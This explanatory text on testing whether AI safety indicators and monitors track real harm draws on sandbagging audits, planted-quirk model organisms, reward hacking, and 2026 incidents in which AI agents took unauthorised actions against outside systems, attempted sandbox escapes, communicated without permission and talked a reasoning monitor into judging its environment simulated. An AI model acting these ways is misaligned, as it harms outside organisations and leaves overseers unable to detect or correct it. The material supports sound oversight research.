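Monitorability can change during training without anyone trying to change it. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers and the right format. They measured monitorability mainly by placing hints in test questions and having a separate model judge from the reasoning whether the hint had influenced the answer.

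The effect depended on the training material. After training on mathematics, programming and science, the highest average score was 0.54 for Qwen3-4B and 0.42 for a smaller DeepSeek model. With instruction-following exercises added to the mix, the scores were 0.63 and 0.50. These are the best results from each training run, so chance may have made them slightly too high, but both models scored higher with the added exercises.

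The average score rose by 0.15 in the first 300 steps of training on the full mix and by another 0.09 in the next 500. When training used mathematics alone, the score rose by 0.11 and then fell by 0.04. Task performance and the score did not reliably rise together, and in some subjects they moved in opposite directions. An operator therefore cannot assume that a more capable version of a model is also easier to monitor.

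The score depends as much on the monitor. Yan and colleagues gave several monitors the same records of reasoning and asked about 11 kinds of behaviour, including flattery, privacy leaks and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task as intended. They asked each question in two forms, one describing the exact behaviour in that task and one in general terms.

| Monitor | Average over 11 behaviours, specific question | Reward hacking, specific question | Reward hacking, general question |
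|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-v4 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.58 |
| Grok-4.6 | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.03 |
| OwlSight | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.41 |

The average ranged from 0.39 to 0.70, even though the monitored models' reasoning was identical in every row. Changing the question affected some results even more. Qwen3.8-Flash fell from 0.41 to 0.03 on reward hacking, well below the 0.25 that random flagging can reach, while GPT-5.6-Luna rose from 0.11 to 0.58.

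Yan and colleagues trained their own monitor, OwlSight, on the same 11 kinds of behaviour that the benchmark covers, so its small lead over Qwen3.8-Flash is weak evidence that it is better for other work. The wide spread among the general-purpose models is more informative, because it shows that a monitorability score always describes a combination of model, monitor, question and task.

If the retailer's score falls from 0.70 to 0.50 after it updates the assistant, staff should use the same monitor and instructions to read both versions' reasoning on the same failed refunds. They should also check whether sensitivity or specificity caused the fall, because a higher threshold might restore specificity but cannot restore sensitivity.

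## Testing whether an indicator tracks the harm it stands for

A monitor's count of false refund claims may be accurate and still be a poor guide to how many customers lose money. An operator can test the link in three ways.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plant a known fault | Whether the indicator responds to the fault, and how often it gives a false alarm on a healthy system | Whether real faults resemble the planted one |
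| Compare with recorded outcomes | Whether harm rises and falls with the indicator | Whether something else causes both |
| Look back from an incident | Whether the indicator gave warning of a harm that occurred | How often the same warning appears when nothing goes wrong |

### Planting a known fault

The retailer can plant a fault in the payment software on a test copy of its service. Staff make 1,000 refund attempts fail, count the assistant's false claims by hand, and check how many of them the indicator reports. They then let 1,000 refunds succeed and count any false claim the indicator reports as a false alarm.

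Researchers who test auditing methods usually train a model to misbehave in a chosen way. They call the result a model organism. Auditors who do not know what the misbehavior is then try to find it.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game of this kind. One team trained five models, two of which were sandbagging, or hiding their true ability during tests. A second team tried to identify which ones were sandbagging. To mislead the second team, the first could also give any model odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives.

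After 160 hours, the auditors had classified one of the five models correctly. They identified one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three healthy models as sandbagging. In a second phase, they could also train the models, and they classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than chance. Training on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the healthy models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

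Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they had too few models to estimate detection rates, but the game still shows why a test needs healthy models. In the first phase, the auditors accused four of the five models. Without the healthy models, the results would have shown a detection rate of one in two and no false accusations.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used many more models in *AuditBench*. They trained each of 14 behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests, into a model in four ways, which made 56 models. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses per investigation. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

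| What the agent could use | Share of investigations that succeeded |
|---|---:|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus summaries of an automated behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a tool that alters activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that writes many texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |

Two of the three added tools made the agent perform worse. The audit summaries helped it find one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 investigations instead of 17. But it relied too heavily on the summaries and missed behaviours it would otherwise have found. In one case the summaries directly described a model's growing enthusiasm, and the agent mistook it for sycophancy. An indicator can therefore respond to a fault while the people or software reading it still draw the wrong conclusion.

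These percentages do not measure false positives, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour. Allowing ten guesses also makes success easier. Someone who knew the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and include the right one 71% of the time.

Developers use such exercises to support claims about real models. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 describes several. In one, an automated audit examined 10 versions of an older Claude model whose system prompts told them to behave strangely, and it identified the odd behaviour in 7. In another, a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two healthy ones. In a third, the audit rated four misaligned models below their healthy counterparts, but a manual review also found worrying behaviour in the healthy models, which Anthropic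 attributes to how it had trained them.

Anthropic concludes that its methods catch at least the large majority of the concerning behaviours it studied. The numbers are so small that a result of 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 35% to 93%. The models were also weaker than Opus 4.6, and Anthropic worked hard to hide the fault in only one of the exercises.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

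Researchers usually plant a fault by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. This training may leave traces that a natural fault would not. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this by planting the same behaviours in different ways. They used three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. For each quirk, they adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often.

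One of their detection tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41% of the time on average across the trained models. It did so only 11% of the time for models in which the researchers had worked the quirk into a normal stage of training, and 16% for models that had learned the quirk by imitating another model's replies.

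These models had only about a billion parameters, so the percentages will not carry over to a commercial assistant. The result is still worrying, because the more realistic training often made a quirk harder to find. Mixing unrelated examples into the training data, another common attempt at realism, had no consistent effect. The detection tools also worked best when they could compare the altered model with its original, and an operator looking for a natural fault may have no fault-free version to compare with.

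Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each detection tool on models made in many different ways. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes also checking whether a model's activations and written reasoning still look natural after researchers plant a fault.

The retailer can have the same problem. Suppose staff write 100 false claims, all beginning "I have issued your refund", and the grader catches 95. They then make the payment software fail and let the assistant respond in its own words. Of 100 false claims the assistant makes this way, the grader catches 70. Staff should expect a sensitivity nearer 70% in live traffic, because the assistant will use its own words there too.

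A planted-fault test cannot show that an indicator predicts behaviour after release. Showing that requires a record of what the model did in deployment. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes audits in which a frontier model tests for four kinds of misbehaviour across 16 simulated scenarios, and acknowledges that the scores do not establish that the model would take the same actions in deployment.

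### A sepsis alarm and patients' records

Hospitals have such records. Epic, a hospital software company, sold a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for the model. In 2021, Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and measured an AUROC of 0.63.

The alarm performed even worse than that score suggests. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, it flagged 18% of stays but caught only 843 of the 2,552 with sepsis, or 33%. About 12% of its flags were correct. Of the patients it caught, 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so the alarm could have improved treatment for about 7% of patients with sepsis.

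A later Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the model's AUROC fell when later predictions were excluded. It was 0.87 with predictions from the whole hospital stay, 0.62 with only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 with only those made before the first order for a blood culture, a test doctors request when they already suspect infection. Much of the model's apparent skill may therefore have come from records of what doctors were already doing. Epic had released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it.

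The retailer should run a similar check. If its grader flags a conversation mainly because the customer writes "my money never came", the flags will correlate with losses but come too late to warn of them. Staff can remove everything after the assistant's claim and see whether the grader still flags the conversation.

### Disengagements, hard braking and crashes

Driverless cars provide data on both early signals and actual harm. California requires companies that test with a safety driver to report disengagements, in which the driver takes over or the software hands back control. For 2022, Cruise reported about one disengagement per 96,000 miles and Waymo about one per 17,000, so Cruise looked more than five times better on this measure. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car with nobody at the wheel. The Cruise car struck her and dragged her. California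 then suspended the company's driverless permits.

One crash does not show that Cruise was less safe than Waymo, but their disengagement rates were already a weak basis for comparing safety. Companies drove on different roads and had some discretion over which takeovers to report. The rates also covered only cars with a safety driver, while the crash involved a car without one.

Crash records are more direct, but they take a long time to build up. In 2025 Kusano and colleagues, most of whom worked for Waymo, compared the crash rate of Waymo's cars over 56.7 million miles without a safety driver to estimated rates for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, but even over that many miles, the estimate depended on a small number of such crashes.

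Near-crashes, in which a driver has to brake or swerve sharply, provide more data than crashes. Guo and colleagues (2010) analysed 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes from a study of 100 ordinary cars fitted with sensors. The two tended to occur together, which supports using near-crashes as an early signal for human drivers. Software changes this relationship because engineers can alter how often a car brakes. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. US investigators reported that Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to reduce erratic behaviour. A count of hard braking would have made that change look like an improvement.

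### Matching false claims to missing refunds

The retailer can compare its indicator with refunds and complaints week by week. In the next table, as before, half of all false claims leave a customer without money. A fifth of those customers complain three weeks later. A sale doubles refund requests in week 3, and a software fault makes false claims more common from week 5.

| Week | Refund requests | False claims | Customers without money after 14 days | Complaints received |
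|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 4 | 50,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 100 |
| 5 | 50,000 | 1,500 | 750 | 100 |
| 6 | 50,000 | 1,500 | 750 | 200 |
| 7 | 50,000 | 1,500 | 750 | 100 |
| 8 | 50,000 | 1,500 | 750 | 150 |

The correlation between false claims and complaints received in the same week is 0.20. If staff instead match each complaint to the week of the conversation, the correlation is 1, because the table leaves out chance variation. They must exclude the last three weeks, since complaints about those conversations have not arrived yet.

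The sale can create a misleading correlation between false claims and missing refunds, even if neither causes the other. Both double in week 3 because refund requests double, but their rates per request stay at 2% and 1%. From week 5 the rates rise to 3% and 1.5%, which is evidence of a link.

A payment outage could still cause both the false claims and the losses. To check this, staff can take customers whose refunds failed and compare those who heard a false claim with those who heard the truth. Half of the first group still lack their money after 14 days. Suppose that 10% of the second group do too, a loss the example has so far ignored. If the groups are otherwise alike, about 100 of the 500 customers who lose money after a false claim would have lost it anyway, and the false claims caused the other 400 losses. The groups may differ, for example if the assistant makes more false claims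 after faults that are hard to repair, so staff should compare customers whose refunds failed with the same error.

An experiment would test this better. For a random half of its customers, the retailer could have the payment software confirm refunds and tell the assistant not to do so. Suppose this cuts false claims in that half from 500 a week to 50. If false claims cause losses at the rate just estimated, the number of these 500 customers left without their refund should fall from 250 to about 70 (25 of the 50 who still hear a false claim and 45 of the 450 who now hear the truth). If it stays near 250, the indicator measures something that does not cause the harm.

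### Looking back from the 2026 incidents

In July and August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had taken unauthorised actions against other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Both companies already had many indicators, so the incidents are an unusually good test of those indicators.

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits did not warn of misalignment this severe. Earlier system cards had described milder forms of the two behaviours that Anthropic now blames for the incidents, which are recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing the task. But Anthropic had never tested its models in a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. The audits therefore lacked content validity, because they measured related behaviour but not in the kind of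 situation where the incidents happened.

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. That search left out some transcripts from tests with internet access, and in August staff found a fourth incident, from January, among them while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding four out of four is reassuring but weak evidence, because a search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in 16.

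In its July report, Anthropic said that the two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed the activity. An indicator that detected the activity would have appeared to give false alarms if it had been checked only against those organisations' reports.

Anthropic also ran several monitors on the first three incidents after the fact.

| Monitor | Result | Complication |
|---|---|---|
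| Classifiers that block cyberattacks | Would have blocked all three | They also flag the instructions for ordinary cybersecurity exercises |
| Classifier that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code | Would have blocked two of three | It too raises many flags in cybersecurity evaluations |
| New monitor that reads the model's reasoning | Missed the Mythos 5 incident | The model's reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated |
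| New monitors that block sandbox escapes | Caught the behaviour reliably | Anthropic built them recently, to detect this kind of behaviour |

The cyberattack classifiers have the best record, but partly because they flag any offensive exercise, including the many in which nothing goes wrong. Anthropic therefore did not use them in its evaluations.

Anthropic then built simulated scenarios that recreate parts of the incidents. The next table shows how often each model took a severely harmful action in one scenario and tried to leave its sandbox in another.

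| Model | Involved in one of the four incidents | Severely harmful action | Sandbox escape attempt |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Mythos 5 | Yes | 82% | 59% |
| Opus 4.8 | No | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5.1 | No | 33% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | No | 31% | 15% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | No | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | Yes | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.6 | Early version | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 5 | No | 12% | 26% |

Mythos 5 clearly stands out in the harmful-action scenario, but Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 rank below four models that were not involved in the incidents. In the sandbox scenario, the three involved models rank second, third and fourth. The rank correlation between the two scenarios across all eight models is exactly zero, so a company could choose a different "safest" model depending on which scenario it used. Anthropic has reservations about using these results to rank its models precisely. The models may also have had different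 numbers of chances to cause an incident. Anthropic designed the scenarios after studying the incidents, so Mythos 5's high score does not independently confirm that the scenarios work.

OpenAI had warning signs but did not recognise what they meant. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how an internal team saw agents communicating and using the internet without permission in late May. On 5 July, after an outage, staff opened a security incident, but the people leading it did not know how significant the agents' communication was. They fixed the faults they had found, and evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

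A security alert started the investigation on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the breach. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its own agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

OpenAI later reread the reasoning its models had written during training. In a training run that contributed to the main model involved, it found rising rates of unauthorised communication and of attempts to probe the surrounding systems. These rates might have been useful early indicators. But OpenAI had first used its knowledge of the incident to make the monitor better at detecting such behaviour, so the result does not show what the monitor would have found at the time.

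It also matters how often the same rates rise without an incident. Suppose a company looks back at 20 training runs, one of which led to an incident. The rate rose before that incident and in 12 of the other 19 runs, so 12 of the 13 rises were false alarms.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. Two earlier warning signs, the observation in May and the incident opened on 5 July, fell outside that period.

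The retailer can avoid some of these problems by also reviewing harmless cases. Staff could take 100 customers who lost money and 100 similar customers who received their refunds, remove the outcomes from the records, and have a colleague look for warning signs. An empty reply from the payment software would be a promising indicator if it appeared in 80 of the loss cases and 5 of the others, but almost useless if it appeared in 80 and 75.

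### Few models and rare harms

Comparisons between models rarely have enough data. With eight models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 before chance is an unlikely explanation, and models from one company are too similar to count as eight independent cases. Researchers can get more data by adding models with deliberately planted faults, or by comparing weeks, versions and groups of users within a single service, as the retailer does. But these methods test something slightly different from whether the score predicts harm in the next model.

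Testing against a rare harm requires a very long record. Suppose a serious failure occurs five times a year at the retailer, and a new version of the assistant halves the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the retailer would need to record about 46 failures with the old version and 23 with the new one. That would take about nine years, even if both versions ran side by side, each at full volume.

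Operators can count near misses instead, but they need to keep checking that near misses track harm, because a change to the software can break the connection. Companies could also pool their records, provided they define the events the same way.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety score may predict harm only because more capable models do better on almost everything. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared dozens of models' general capability scores with their results on safety benchmarks. Scores on several of the benchmarks largely rose with capability, with a correlation of about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The researchers called it "safetywashing" to present such gains as progress on safety. Scores on other benchmarks, including one for hazardous knowledge, got worse as capability rose.

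More recent work suggests that public benchmark results contain even less independent information than their number implies. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. In groups of models tested on the same benchmarks, two factors explained over 90% of the differences in their scores. Most of the benchmarks measure abilities such as mathematics and coding, so the study does not show how much independent information safety scores add. Only 23% of the possible results were available, and companies had run the benchmarks under different conditions.

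An analyst can remove the influence of capability with a partial correlation. If *r*ₛₕ is the correlation between the safety score and harm, *r*ₛ꜀ that between the safety score and capability, and *r*ₕ꜀ that between harm and capability, then

partial correlation = (*r*ₛₕ − *r*ₛ꜀ *r*ₕ꜀) / √[(1 − *r*ₛ꜀²)(1 − *r*ₕ꜀²)].

Suppose the retailer compares many candidate models. The safety score has a correlation of −0.6 with false refund claims and 0.8 with capability, and capability has a correlation of −0.7 with false claims. The partial correlation is

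(−0.6 + 0.56) / √(0.36 × 0.51) = −0.09,

so among equally capable models the safety score predicts almost nothing.

The retailer could still use such a score to choose a model, but a capability score would work just as well. The score could be misleading for harms that become more likely as models become more capable, such as breaking out of a test environment, because it might improve while the danger grows. A supplier should therefore publish each safety score's correlation with capability and compare models of similar capability.

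### Scores that developers optimise

An indicator may stop tracking harm once developers use it to make decisions, as approval ratings did in the GPT-4o sycophancy episode. This is partly due to chance. Suppose the retailer tries 20 new prompts, none of which changes the assistant's behaviour, and grades 20,000 conversations with each. The average count is 20 false claims per prompt, but the lowest of the 20 counts will be about 12. If staff choose that prompt, they will believe they have cut false claims by 40%.

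Testing the chosen prompt on a fresh sample would correct this error. It would not help if the prompt had only changed the wording of the false claims, because the same grader would miss them again. To detect those claims, the retailer needs a held-out indicator, which staff never use when choosing prompts or training the model. This could be a different grader's score or, better, the number of customers who still have not received their money after 14 days.

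Anthropic argues in section 4.2.3 of its risk report that optimisation of this kind was limited for Opus 4.6. Its audits generate new scenarios in each run, and it did not train on the data or specific scenarios from these tests. Public test sets contained marker text that let Anthropic exclude them. It trained on separate examples about sycophancy and similar behaviours, but not on examples of the most serious kinds of sabotage it tests for.

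This is a good argument against the most direct problem, a model that has learned the answers to its tests, but it does not cover repeated selection. If a company changes its training whenever an audit score is poor and keeps the changes that improve the score, the audit shapes the model even though no test scenario enters the training data. The incident with the early version of Opus 4.6 does not show that this happened, because the audits had not included that kind of situation.

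Since the incidents, Anthropic has made its three new scenarios a standard part of pre-release testing, which gives its developers a reason to improve those scores in particular. It has also built a held-out test of biased reasoning. Adding more alignment exercises to training improved results on this test, which suggests that the improvement extended beyond the exercises. But if Anthropic now uses this test to choose between training methods, it will need a new held-out test.

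### When a bad score stops a release

Withholding a model because of its safety score can also prevent developers from collecting the evidence that would show whether the score was right. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. If those tests were accurate, the decision prevented harm. But without public use, there is no record of harm to compare with the test results, and the same would be true if OpenAI had shelved a safe model.

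If a company releases only the models that score well on a test, data from those models will understate how well the test predicts harm. Suppose that test scores have a correlation of 0.70 with later harm across every model the company builds. Among the released models, the correlation will be about 0.51 if the company releases only the better-scoring half, and about 0.37 if it releases only the best-scoring tenth.

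Banks have the same problem with rejected loan applicants, so some lend to a small random sample of them to learn how many would have repaid. A retailer could similarly deploy a version of its assistant that scored slightly worse on politeness, but no company should do this with a model that may attack other people's systems.

A safer method is deployment simulation, in which the blocked model answers customers' messages but nobody receives its replies. Staff can check whether it makes as many false claims as its safety score suggested. They can't observe the financial losses those claims would have caused, so they must estimate them from the link between false claims and losses in versions that customers have used. The more the blocked model differs from those versions, the less reliable the estimate.
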